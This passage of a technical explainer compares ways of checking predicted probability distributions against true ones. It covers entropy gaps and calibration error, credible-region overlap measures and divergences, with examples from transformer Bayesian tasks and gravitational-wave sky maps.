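| Prediction | Entropy H(q) | Log loss | Entropy gap | Entropy calibration error | KL(p‖q) |
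|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (peaks too narrow) | 1.42 | 2.91 | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.80 |
| C (left mode missing) | 1.42 | 10.42 | −0.69 | −9.00 | 8.31 |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 2.57 | 2.57 | +0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 1.74 | 2.62 | −0.37 | −0.87 | 0.51 |

B and C have the same entropy. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a kind of effective width, which for a flat density is the length of the interval. The target has an effective width of 8.2. Halving the width of both peaks cuts this to 4.1, and so does deleting one of two equal peaks. Either change lowers the entropy by log 2, apart from 0.004 nats due to the slight overlap of the target's peaks. So we can't use entropy alone to distinguish over-confidence from the loss of a mode.

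The two errors can also cancel out in the entropy. The single Gaussian N(3,4) lacks the left mode, but its one peak is twice as wide as the target's right peak. Its entropy matches the target's to two decimals, at 2.11, although its forward divergence is 1.88.

The entropy calibration error does separate B from C, because half of the real outcomes fall where C has almost no density. But its size depends on how far away the missing mode is. If the two modes were twice as far apart, C's error would be −36 instead of −9, while its entropy gap would stay at −0.69. Unlike the gap, which measures how much of the spread is missing, the error measures how improbable the real outcomes are under the network's prediction.

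### Why D has no entropy calibration error

D has the wrong shape, yet its entropy equals its log loss exactly. For any Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², the entropy calibration error simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{E\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This formula only compares the actual squared error with the predicted variance. D has the target's mean and variance, so the two agree, whatever the target's shape. The formula is also asymmetric, because its value can be arbitrarily negative for a Gaussian that is far too narrow but never exceeds +½ for one that is far too wide.

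A more general explanation uses temperature. Raise the density to a power β and rescale it so that it integrates to 1. Powers below 1 flatten it and powers above 1 sharpen it. Differentiating the log loss with respect to β at β = 1 gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = L(p,q) - H(q)$$

which is minus the entropy calibration error. A negative error thus means that flattening q slightly would lower the log loss, and a positive one that sharpening it would. Cao and colleagues use the same condition in their theory: if no change of temperature improves the log loss, the entropy is calibrated. Flattening or sharpening a Gaussian gives another Gaussian, and D is already the best one, so its error has to be zero.

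This also means that tuning a single number, the power applied to the prediction, can remove the error. For B, a power of ¼ restores the correct widths and gives almost exactly A. For C, the best power gives N(3,19), a very wide curve centred on the prediction's only mode. For E, the best power makes the peaks about 1.4 times too wide, with weights of roughly 0.26 and 0.74. All three adjusted predictions have zero entropy calibration error, but only B's is correct.

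A flat prediction also passes this check. If q gives each of K answers the same probability, −log q is log K whichever one occurs, so the log loss equals the entropy for every target on those answers. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for squared error. If a classifier always gives a yes-or-no event a probability of ½, its predicted and actual squared losses are both ¼, even if the event always happens.

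Models that ignore part of their input form another large class of failures. If q is exactly right given some summary g(x) of the input, its entropy calibration error is zero for the same reason that its PIT histogram is flat. The entropy gap is not zero, and its average equals the information about y that x contains and g(x) leaves out. This average is ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, for the climatological forecaster, and ½ log 1.36, or 0.15 nats, for the model of Zhao and colleagues that used only one of its two inputs. The entropy gap can thus reveal an error that coverage misses, but computing it requires H(p).

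### Transformers with known answers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks for which H(p) is known exactly at every step. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences that each follow a newly drawn hidden rule. There are too many possible rules for a network to memorise.

In the first task, the rule is a bijection, which maps each of V = 20 symbols to a different one of the same 20. The network sees k−1 pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. All it can know is that the answer is not one of the outputs already used, so the exact prediction is uniform over the V−k+1 that remain, with an entropy in bits of

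$$H(p) = \log_2(V - k + 1)$$

This starts at 4.32 bits. The first pair lowers it by only 0.07 bits. The reductions then grow, and the last one, from two candidates to one, is a full bit.

The second task is a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves randomly between five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. The start of each sequence specifies the probabilities, and the network has to update its predictions after every symbol. The forward algorithm, a standard recursion, gives the exact answer.

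Agarwal and colleagues average |H(q) − H(p)| over all positions. They call this "entropy calibration error", but it is the absolute entropy gap, because it compares q with the exact p. Cao and colleagues instead study the comparison with log loss. Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures, including two recurrent networks, Mamba and the older LSTM, which compress earlier input into a fixed-size state, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence at once.

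| Architecture | Absolute entropy gap, bijection (bits) | Absolute entropy gap, hidden Markov model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

A network that always predicted a uniform distribution over all 20 symbols would have a gap of about 1.1 bits on the bijection task if inputs never repeated. The MLP's gap is larger, at 1.85 bits, probably because some test sequences did repeat inputs, and the exact entropy in those cases is zero. The LSTM does well on bijections, where it only has to track which outputs have been used, but fails on the second task, where the beliefs change at every step.

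A separate transformer, tuned for the hidden Markov task, had a gap of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. On longer sequences the gap rose smoothly, to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned the recursion rather than a fixed 20-step calculation. A variant without attention in its top two layers had a gap of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, so the two networks look almost equally good at the training length, but the variant's gap grew to 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 at 50.

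The two transformers each have about 2.7 million parameters, but their gaps on the hidden Markov task differ by a factor of about 650. Because the setup matters so much, Mamba's lead over the transformer in the table is weak evidence that its design suits the task better. The LSTM's failure is stronger evidence about its design, since its result varied by only 0.003 bits over five training runs, though a different training recipe might still help it.

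### When matching entropy is enough

Entropy works unusually well for bijections because the target is uniform. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) gives the relevant identity. For any distribution q on m answers, with U the uniform distribution on them,

$$H(q) = \log m - KL(q\|U)$$

As long as q assigns probability only to the remaining outputs, the entropy gap equals minus the reverse KL divergence. The gap is then zero only if q is correct, so there is no need to check the shape separately.

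The guarantee no longer holds if q puts mass on outputs that are already used, because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which output gets which. For example, with ten outputs used and ten left, a network that spread its probability evenly over the used ones would have exactly the right entropy but would always be wrong. In the hidden Markov task, swapping the probabilities of two states also leaves the entropy unchanged.

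Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and they also checked their transformers' full distributions on 2,000 new sequences. For new inputs in the bijection task, the KL divergence was 0.0008 nats and the total variation distance was 0.027. Total variation is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the hidden Markov model, the KL divergence was 0.0001 nats and the total variation distance was 0.018.

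These KL divergences are too small for the total variation distances reported with them. Pinsker's inequality requires the divergence to be at least twice the square of the distance, which would be 0.0015 and 0.0006, so at least one figure in each pair must be wrong or follow another definition. The paper also labels the divergence as KL(q||p), from the model to the exact answer. In the bijection task that would be infinite, because a softmax gives some probability to outputs that have already been used, while p gives them none. The reported values presumably use the forward direction or a small floor. All the figures are small, so the transformers probably come close to the exact distributions, but the figures may be less precise than stated.

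A third task was linear regression with Gaussian noise. A Gaussian with the right width has the right entropy wherever its centre is, so comparing entropies can't detect a misplaced centre. For this task, Agarwal and colleagues instead reported the KL divergence, which was 0.034 nats for the transformer and 0.22 nats for an MLP of similar size.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the problem harder by also leaving the kind of rule uncertain. In the basic version of the task, a coin flip decides whether a sequence of 16 symbols follows a rotation, which adds the same constant to every input and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary bijection. The exact prediction is an average of the predictions for the two cases, weighted by the probability of each case given the pairs so far.

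The exact entropy drops quickly here, to 0.056 bits after three pairs that fit a rotation. An arbitrary bijection would rarely fit one by accident, so the probability of a rotation is by then 99.5%. A network that only ruled out outputs already used would have an entropy of 3.7 bits, so the gap between the predicted and exact entropy at this point shows whether the network has recognised the rule.

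Dalal and colleagues trained transformers with 2.8 million parameters on several such choices. In one condition the tokens were integers with a fixed meaning, and in the other each sequence used a new random relabelling of the symbols. For rotations and multiplication, the relabelled sequences began with a key that specified the relabelling.

| Choice between rules | Absolute entropy gap, integers (bits) | Absolute entropy gap, relabelled symbols (bits) |
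|---|---|---|
| Rotation or any bijection | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant or any bijection | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapping symbols in pairs or any bijection | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swapping in pairs or cycling in threes | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Polynomial or any bijection | 1.05–1.42 | – |

Relabelling causes failures on rules that need arithmetic, but not on rules that only concern which symbol maps to which. Model size made little difference to these failures, and a transformer with 316 million parameters still had a gap of 1.17 bits on relabelled rotations. The gap was only 0.009 bits when the labels were arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence, so the difficulty lies in combining arithmetic with labels that change from one sequence to the next.

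Dalal and colleagues also report the KL divergence for the polynomials, and it nearly equals the entropy gap, which they don't discuss. For degree 1, the gap of 1.11 bits is 0.77 nats, and the divergence is 0.76 nats. For degrees 2 to 5, the gaps are 0.73, 0.73, 0.98 and 0.88 nats, and the divergences are 0.73, 0.72, 0.99 and 0.88. By the identity at the start of this section, if the gap equals the forward divergence, the entropy calibration error must be zero. We would expect this from a network that doesn't detect the polynomial and spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs. Its log loss would almost exactly match its entropy, so a check based on outcomes alone would miss the failure.

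Dalal and colleagues also tested five general language models from 2024 and 2025 on the pair-swapping task. Ranking them by absolute entropy gap would put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, with the smallest gap at 0.55 bits, even though it had the largest error in the probability of the correct kind of rule, 0.50. GPT-4o had a slightly larger gap, 0.60 bits, but a much smaller error, 0.18.

### Averages over inputs

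The transformer studies take absolute values of the gaps before averaging. Averaging signed gaps would let opposite errors cancel. Suppose every input has the two-peaked target and the network predicts B for 40% of the inputs and D for the rest. The average entropy gap is about zero (0.4 × −0.69 + 0.6 × 0.46), even though every prediction is wrong. The average entropy calibration error is −0.60, which reveals a problem here, but its positive and negative values can also cancel.

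Taking the absolute value at each input works for the entropy gap if H(p) is known there. It doesn't work for the entropy calibration error, because one outcome per input gives far too noisy an estimate of the log loss. An appendix by Cao and colleagues gives a conditional definition that avoids some of the cancellation. It groups inputs by predicted entropy and requires the average log loss in each group to equal that entropy. In the example, the inputs with a predicted entropy of 1.42 would have an average log loss of 2.91. Errors can still cancel among inputs with the same predicted entropy.

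Gollakota and colleagues use a second model to predict the network's loss from the input. If it predicts the loss better than the network's own entropy does, the network is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, finding such a loss predictor is essentially equivalent to finding such a group. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the network's miscalibration. The method can't detect errors in the blind spot, where the loss is the same whatever the outcome, so they suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

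### Units and changes of variable

For continuous outcomes, entropy depends on the units. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches every density by a factor of 1.8 and adds log 1.8, or 0.59 nats, to its entropy. H(q), H(p) and the log loss all shift by this amount, so it cancels in both differences. It doesn't cancel in ratios, so it makes no sense to report that B's entropy is "33% too low". In a unit about 8.2 times larger, the target's entropy would be zero and the percentage would be undefined.

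A nonlinear change of variable does more damage. If z = g(y), every entropy changes by the average of log |g′(y)| under its own distribution. That average is generally different for q and p, so the gap changes:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + E_q\big[\log|g'(y)|\big] - E_p\big[\log|g'(y)|\big]$$

Suppose y is the logarithm of a mass and we switch to the mass itself, z = e^y. Then log |g′(y)| is y, and the gap changes by the predicted mean minus the target mean. For E, whose mean is 2.4 while the target's is 0, the gap goes from −0.37 to +2.03, so the same prediction now looks too spread out instead of too concentrated. For C, it goes from −0.69 to +2.31. For the mirror image of E, which has the larger weight on the left, it would go to −2.77.

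The entropy calibration error changes by the same amount, and only the KL divergence stays the same. The sign of an entropy gap for a continuous outcome is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen scale. Discrete outcomes don't have this problem, because renaming the answers doesn't change their probabilities.

### Estimating entropy from samples

If the model provides a density, H(q) is easy to estimate by drawing samples from q and averaging −log q over them. Cao and colleagues do this for text. The estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. With 1,000 samples, its standard error is 0.02 nats for a one-dimensional Gaussian and 0.22 nats for a 100-dimensional one.

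When the density isn't available, the obvious method is to count how often each answer occurs and compute the entropy of the frequencies. This estimate is too low on average because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the frequencies lower it more than they raise it. For example, 20 samples from a uniform distribution over 16 answers usually miss a few of the answers, and the average estimate is 3.36 bits, 0.64 below the true value of 4.

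Dalal and colleagues had to estimate entropy from 20 samples per position for the Claude and Gemini models, which tends to make the estimate too low. For the OpenAI models, they had the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other answers, which makes the estimate too high if anything. The sampling bias can be larger than the difference between the models, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 0.05 bits over GPT-4o on entropy could easily be an artefact. Dalal and colleagues themselves advise against reading much into the exact ranking.

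For continuous outcomes, one can estimate the entropy H(q) by placing a small bump on each sample from q and using the resulting smoothed density in place of q. Averaging the negative log of this density over fresh samples gives an estimate that is too high on average, because its expected value is H(q) plus the divergence between q and the smoothed density. Reusing the samples that carry the bumps can make the estimate far too low, because narrow bumps give those points a very high density. The same kind of over-fitting makes training loss misleadingly low.

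H(p) is harder to estimate because real data rarely provide many outcomes for one input. Cao and colleagues note that researchers working with text often use the log loss of a good model instead. This log loss can't be below H(p). The entropy calibration error uses the network's own log loss. If another model has a lower log loss on the same data, using that lower value as the reference brings the result closer to the true gap, though never above it.

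### How much entropy can differ

When the number of possible answers is finite, a small error in the probabilities can only cause a limited error in the entropy. For d answers and a total variation distance δ of at most 1 − 1/d, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) states the sharp bound

$$|H(p) - H(q)| \le \delta \log(d-1) + h(\delta)$$

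where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1−δ) log(1−δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The bound is reached when p is certain of one answer and q moves a share δ of the mass evenly to all the others. With 20 answers and δ = 0.1, that changes the entropy by 0.89 bits.

*A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for conditional entropy, which is the entropy averaged over inputs. As stated in *Some Problems Concerning Quantum Channels and Entropies* (2023), the bound has the same form, where d is the number of possible answers. It doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

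The bound also gives the minimum error for a given entropy gap. With 16 possible outputs, a gap of 1.28 bits, as on the relabelled rotations, requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.16, so the network must have misplaced at least 16% of the probability on average. But a small gap does not imply a small error. For the bijection transformer, a distance of 0.027 would allow a gap of up to 0.29 bits, about a hundred times the 0.003 bits that Agarwal and colleagues measured in their main run. The network that puts its probability on the ten used outputs has no gap, even though its distance is 1.

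The bound grows with the number of answers. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) notes that for an infinite list, total variation puts no informative limit on the difference in entropy. The same holds for continuous outcomes. If we take 1% of a density's mass and spread it evenly over an interval of length M, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the entropy grows by roughly 0.01 log M, which has no upper limit. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) cites a bound that uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance also counts how far the mass has to move, so moving even a little mass very far makes it large.

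## What does the overlap of predicted and true credible regions reveal?

Comparing credible regions takes into account where a prediction puts its mass. Entropy doesn't depend on location, so a prediction centred in the wrong place can have exactly the right entropy. If the true distribution is known, or a trusted sampler provides a reference for it, we can compute the 90% highest-density regions of p and q and measure how much they overlap. Unlike coverage, which pools outcomes over many inputs, this comparison works at a single input.

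### Computing the regions

With one to three dimensions, a grid is enough:

1. Divide the space into small cells of equal size and compute the probability of each.
2. Sort the cells from most to least probable.
3. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities, until the sum reaches 90%.
4. Keep the cells counted so far. Their number times the size of one cell is the region's volume, and each group of adjoining cells is one piece of the region.

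*Prospects for characterizing Population III remnants with next-generation gravitational-wave observatories* (2026) builds credible regions on the sky by sorting posterior samples into equal-area pixels, ranking the pixels by sample count and keeping the smallest set that contains the desired share of samples. If the areas were unequal, a large pixel could outrank a smaller one where the samples are denser.

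In six dimensions, a grid with 100 cells per axis would have a trillion cells. Taking the threshold c from the sorted density values of samples, as in the first section, still works there. The same samples give the volume of the region R_q:

$$|R_q| = E_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{q(y)\ge c\}}{q(y)}\right]$$

### Measures of overlap

The Jaccard index is the volume that the two regions share, divided by the volume that they cover together:

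$$J = \frac{|R_p \cap R_q|}{|R_p \cup R_q|}$$

It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for disjoint ones. A region of the wrong size lowers it just as a region in the wrong place does. Ouzriat, Sordini and Di Renzo (2025), in *Characterizing Low-Latency Sky Localization in Multi-Detector Gravitational-Wave Networks*, therefore divide J by the ratio of the smaller volume to the larger. With S for the smaller region and L for the larger, the rescaled index is

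$$J' = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|S|} \cdot \frac{|L|}{|S \cup L|}$$

This equals 1 whenever the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger, however different their sizes.

Two other measures use probability instead of volume. β-recall is the share of the true mass that falls inside the predicted region, and α-precision is the share of the predicted mass that falls inside the true region. Both names come from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021). The ideal value of each is the level of the region, so 0.90 for a 90% region, not 1.

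Alaa and colleagues prove that q equals p if, at every level, both shares equal that level. If the predicted region at some level holds exactly that share of p's mass, then p's highest-density region can't be larger, because it is the smallest set with that share. By the same reasoning, the second measure implies that the predicted region can't be larger than p's, so the two regions have equal volume. The smallest set is unique unless the density has flat stretches, so they are the same region. Two densities whose regions agree at every level must be equal.

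The first share alone isn't enough to detect every error. In the earlier example, where a network predicts two equal peaks but each input has only one, the predicted region contains the right amount of true mass at every level, yet only 45% of the predicted mass lies inside the true 90% region.

### Overlap for the five predictions

The target's 90% region consists of two intervals, each 3.3 long, around −3 and 3. The last column of the table is explained below.

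| Prediction | Pieces | Jaccard index | True mass in predicted region | Predicted mass in true region | Overlapping coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B (peaks too narrow) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| C (left mode missing) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 2 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

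The Jaccard index is the same for B and C, because each predicted region is half of the true one. It is also higher for D, whose region includes the whole gap, than for the other three wrong predictions. The rescaled index does worse here. It is 1 for B, C and D, because in each case one region contains the other, and 0.70 for E.

The two one-sided shares distinguish predictions that are too narrow from those that are too wide. B is too narrow, so its region contains too little of the true mass, while almost all of its own mass lies in the true region. D is too wide and shows the opposite pattern. The peaks that C and E do predict have the right location and width, so both have the ideal value of 0.90 in the second column and fall short only in the first. Moving both of A's peaks one unit to the right would lower both shares to 0.74.

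Counting pieces gives the clearest distinction between B and C. E also has two pieces, but they are 4.3 and 0.8 long.

*SoftCVI* (Ward, Beaumont and Fasiolo, 2024) uses the first share to compare ways of fitting q to a posterior. In a task whose posterior has four symmetric modes, training on the reverse KL divergence often distributed the mass badly among the modes and sometimes missed modes. Either these errors or overly narrow peaks can lower the share of reference samples inside the predicted region, but a plot of the samples can show which is responsible.

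Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, separates errors of size from errors of shape. His shape loss is the region's volume minus that of the smallest set with the same true coverage. It is zero for B, whose region is exactly the target's 59% region under the wrong label, 0.9 for C, 0.6 for D and 1.4 for E. This is why relabelling repaired B's region completely but not the others. In an example much like D, Ohn fits a single Gaussian to a two-peaked distribution, and the Gaussian's 90% region actually covers 98%.

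### The overlapping coefficient

All the measures so far depend on the chosen level. The overlapping coefficient does not:

$$\mathrm{OVL}(p,q) = \int \min\big(p(y|x),\, q(y|x)\big)\, dy$$

The overlap is the area that lies under both curves. Lu and Lee (*Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*, 2023) use it to decide how strongly subgroups in a clinical trial should share information, and note that it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. For E, the overlap is 0.5 at the right mode and 0.1 at the left, for a total of 0.60.

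The coefficient is symmetric, so it has the same weakness as the Jaccard index. D and E have nearly the same value, although one fills the gap and the other has the wrong weights. The coefficient does limit the coverage error of any region, because the probabilities that p and q assign to a set can differ by at most 1 − OVL. For B that limit is 0.32, and the coverage error of its 90% region is close to it, at 0.31.

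Another advantage is that the coefficient, like the KL divergence, stays the same if we change variables. The Jaccard index can change because it compares highest-density regions, and stretching the axis can change which points have the highest density.

But a high overlapping coefficient doesn't guarantee a good region. Ohn shows that if the density error is at most r at every point, the shape loss is of order r², apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The coefficient measures only the total absolute error, and if that is of size r, the shape loss can be of order r, which is much larger when r is small.

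### A study of sky maps

Gravitational-wave detectors pick up signals from merging black holes and neutron stars. Telescopes then search for light from the merger using a sky map, a posterior distribution over the source's position. Ouzriat and colleagues checked such maps with P–P plots, the rescaled Jaccard index of 90% regions, and the KL divergence in both directions. They tested BAYESTAR, a program that computes the posterior from the signal's timing, phase and strength at each detector. BAYESTAR is not a neural network, but the same checks apply to a network's posterior.

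They simulated about 30,000 detectable signals, 10,000 each from pairs of black holes, pairs of neutron stars and mixed pairs. For every signal, they made four maps: one from the two American LIGO detectors (Hanford and Livingston), one from each LIGO detector paired with the Italian detector Virgo, and one from all three. They ran the set once with idealised noise in all three detectors and once with real noise in Virgo.

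The P–P plots compared the maps with the true positions and showed over-confidence. With the two LIGO detectors and idealised noise, the curves deviated from the diagonal by 13 standard deviations for black-hole pairs, 15 for mixed pairs and 8 for neutron-star pairs. Adding Virgo reduced the neutron-star figure to 2.3. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for an error rather than its size. With 10,000 signals of each type, the p-values imply largest gaps from the diagonal of roughly 7, 8 and 4 percentage points for the two LIGO detectors, and 1.5 for neutron stars with all three detectors. In a random subset of 500 signals per type, no deviation of the three-detector maps exceeded 2.9 standard deviations, so a smaller study would probably have found little wrong.

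The Jaccard index added information about single events, which a P–P plot pools. It didn't compare a map with the truth, but a two-detector map with the three-detector map of the same signal:

| Detector added | Median rescaled Jaccard index | Maps with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo, idealised noise | 0.90–0.91 | 3.4–3.8% |
| Virgo, real noise | 0.89–0.90 | 1.6–2.3% |
| Hanford, idealised noise | 0.95 | 0.5–1.0% |
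| Livingston, idealised noise | 0.96 | 1.1–1.5% |

When Virgo received a fairly strong signal, about 10% of the LIGO maps had no overlap with the corresponding three-detector map. In most of these cases, the three-detector map was the better guide to the source, so a telescope following the LIGO map would have searched the wrong area.

Disjoint regions are not in themselves a sign of bad calibration. If both maps were exact posteriors, the source would lie inside the three-detector region, and therefore outside the two-detector region, in 90% of disjoint pairs. Since the source would lie outside the two-detector region in only 10% of all pairs, up to 11% of pairs could be disjoint. The observed 3.5% is well below this limit.

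The KL divergence uses the whole map instead of one contour, and comparing its two directions helped to tell a sharper map from a displaced one. If the third detector only narrows the map, the divergence from the two-detector map to the three-detector map is the larger of the two, because the narrow map is a poor approximation of the wide one. Most signals followed this pattern. A distinct group of maps from the LIGO pair showed the reverse, because adding Virgo had moved the probability to places where the LIGO map had little. However, a map that drops one of two separate patches has the same asymmetry as one that narrows both, so the asymmetry does not distinguish C from B.

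Ouzriat and colleagues then applied the measures to 34 real alerts from LIGO and Virgo's third observing run. All the regions overlapped, with median overlap indices of 0.84 to 0.90. Five alerts stood out, of which three were probably noise and two were almost certainly real mergers whose estimated position had shifted when Virgo was added. One of these mergers had an overlap index of 0.94, so it stood out because of its KL divergence instead. This is encouraging for a screening tool, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms.

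Ouzriat and colleagues always treat the three-detector region as the smaller one when they compute the index, so a region that grows without moving scores below 1. Growth by a factor of 1.74 is enough to give 0.33. One of the three suspicious alerts had exactly that score against the LIGO map, and its region had grown, so the low score does not necessarily mean that the map moved.

More recent results look better for BAYESTAR. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (2026), which covers the fourth observing run, reports a P–P curve well within the expected band. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because an error of a few percentage points only shows up with thousands of events.

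### Why a smaller region is not better in itself

Area alone is not enough to judge a sky map, although a small region takes less telescope time to search. *Method to get Better Sky Maps in a GstLAL Low-Latency Analysis* (2026) states that a smaller area shows that a map is more precise, not that it is more accurate. Similarly, B's 90% region is half as long as the exact one only because it leaves out 41% of the outcomes.

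Astronomers test accuracy with the searched area, which is the area they cover when they scan the map from the densest pixel downwards until they reach the true position. In our example, the average searched length is 3.2 for A, 3.2 for B, 6.8 for C, 6.0 for D and 3.9 for E. B does as well as the exact prediction because it ranks the points in the same order. The searched area therefore detects a wrong ranking but not over-confidence, which has to be found with a P–P plot.

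An early neural sky locator shows why both are necessary. In *Pre-merger sky localization of gravitational waves from binary neutron star mergers*, Chatterjee and Wen (2023) trained normalizing flows to locate neutron-star pairs up to 58 seconds before they merge. They compared the flows with BAYESTAR on 2,000 simulated events at each of six times before the merger. At most of these times the flow had a smaller median 90% area, which alone would have made it look better than BAYESTAR. But the searched areas were about the same, so the smaller regions didn't help find the sources sooner, and the flow's P–P curves left the 95% band around the diagonal at five of the six times.

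*Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts* (2025) compares a newer neural method, AMPLFI, with BAYESTAR. The searched areas again agreed within the statistical error, and this time the network's regions passed the calibration test. Searched area doesn't capture whether a map has several modes, so the paper also plots the angle between the map's peak and the true position. In one group of events the peak is near the true position, and in another it is near the opposite point of the sky.

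### Dependence on the level

Overlap at a single credible level can be misleading. Of the four wrong predictions, D has the highest Jaccard index at 90% (0.63) but the lowest at 50% (zero). Its 50% region lies between −2.1 and 2.1, while the target's two intervals begin 2.3 from the centre, so the regions don't overlap. At 50%, the index is still 0.50 for B and C, and it is 0.47 for E.

The number of pieces in a region also changes with the level. E's left mode is so low that E's region includes it only above a level of about 87%. At 80%, E's region is a single piece, so E looks as if it had lost the mode. Above 99.7%, even the exact region is a single piece, because it includes the gap between the modes.

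Plotting the two shares against the level avoids choosing a single level arbitrarily. At every level, C's predicted region contains half the stated share of the true mass, while the true region contains the correct share of the predicted mass. Alaa and colleagues summarise each curve by its average distance from the diagonal, rescaled so that a perfect curve scores 1. C would score 0.5 on the first curve (recall) and 1 on the second (precision).

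### Many dimensions

Volume overlap collapses as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the prediction is 10% too narrow in each. The predicted region lies inside the true one, so the Jaccard index is 0.9^d. The probability shares fall much more slowly:

| Dimensions | Jaccard index | True mass in predicted 90% region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
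| 10 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.40 |

An index near zero can mean that the predicted region misses the true one entirely, or that a modest error is repeated in every direction. The rescaled index equals 1 in all three rows, so it does not distinguish these cases.

Credible regions also become hard to compute in high dimensions. Chevaux, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Credible rectangles for high-dimensional posterior comparison*, note that kernel density estimation typically fails above about 100 dimensions. For brain scans with thousands of parameters, they replace highest-density regions with boxes made from one interval per parameter. They acknowledge that these boxes are a poor choice for distributions with several modes.

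Estimates based on samples alone have further problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, used simple artificial distributions to test six pairs of measures for generative models, including α-precision and β-recall. In each pair, one measures how realistic the generated samples are and the other measures how much of the real distribution they cover. When a single wide component replaced two real modes, as in D, all six measures of realism behaved sensibly and all six measures of coverage failed. This fits the exact values for D, whose error shows up as predicted mass outside the true region. But α-precision and β-recall also failed when nine of ten modes disappeared, which the exact definitions would catch. Both estimates depend heavily on how well they embed the data so that typical samples lie near the centre of a sphere.

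In another of their tests, two cubes with sides of length 1 shared 20% of their volume. In 64 dimensions, the cubes must then overlap along 97.5% of each side, so points from one lie very close to points from the other. None of the measures came near the correct value of 0.2. *GICDM* (2026) describes a related distortion in distance-based measures. In high dimensions, a few generated points become close neighbours of many real points, which makes coverage look better than it is.

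### Smoothing

When a model gives only samples, the estimated regions depend on how much we smooth the samples. Too little smoothing makes the regions too small. For example, if a posterior is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, the correct 90% region has 9,000. With 5,000 samples and no smoothing, at most 5,000 pixels contain a sample, so the estimated region has at most 4,500.

Too much smoothing has the opposite effect and can hide an error completely. Placing a Gaussian bump on each sample adds the bump's variance to every peak. B's peaks have variance 0.25, so bumps with variance 0.75, or a standard deviation of 0.87, turn B into the exact target. A common rule of thumb gives this same width for 700 samples from B. It sets the bump's standard deviation to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the data times n^(−1/5). The result is this large because the rule assumes a single peak, so it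 treats the distance between the modes as part of that peak's width.

Chatterjee and Wen used bumps of one fixed width for all events and suspect that this caused the deviations in their P–P plots. A fixed width also sets a minimum area for the credible region. On the sky, a bump with a standard deviation of one degree has a 90% region of about 14 square degrees, and no map smoothed with it can have a smaller one. Their network placed far fewer sources within 10 square degrees than BAYESTAR did, which is consistent with such a minimum, though they suggest that more training data and better tuning might also help.

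One can choose the kernel width to make the estimated region accurate. Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, minimise the expected size of the symmetric difference, the set of points in either the true or the estimated region but not both. *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation* (2010) does the same in one dimension. The best width for the region generally differs from the best width for the whole density, because only errors near the threshold move the region's boundary. Normalizing flows and mixture density networks need no smoothing because they give the density directly.

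## What do divergences between the predicted and the true distribution reveal?

Credible regions depend on which points lie above a density threshold, but not on how far they are from it. A divergence uses the ratio of the two densities at every point, so a prediction that gives an outcome a thousandth of its true density scores far worse than one that gives it half.

Unlike the forward and reverse KL divergences, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats p and q alike. It compares both with their average, m = ½(p + q):

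$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\|m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\|m)$$

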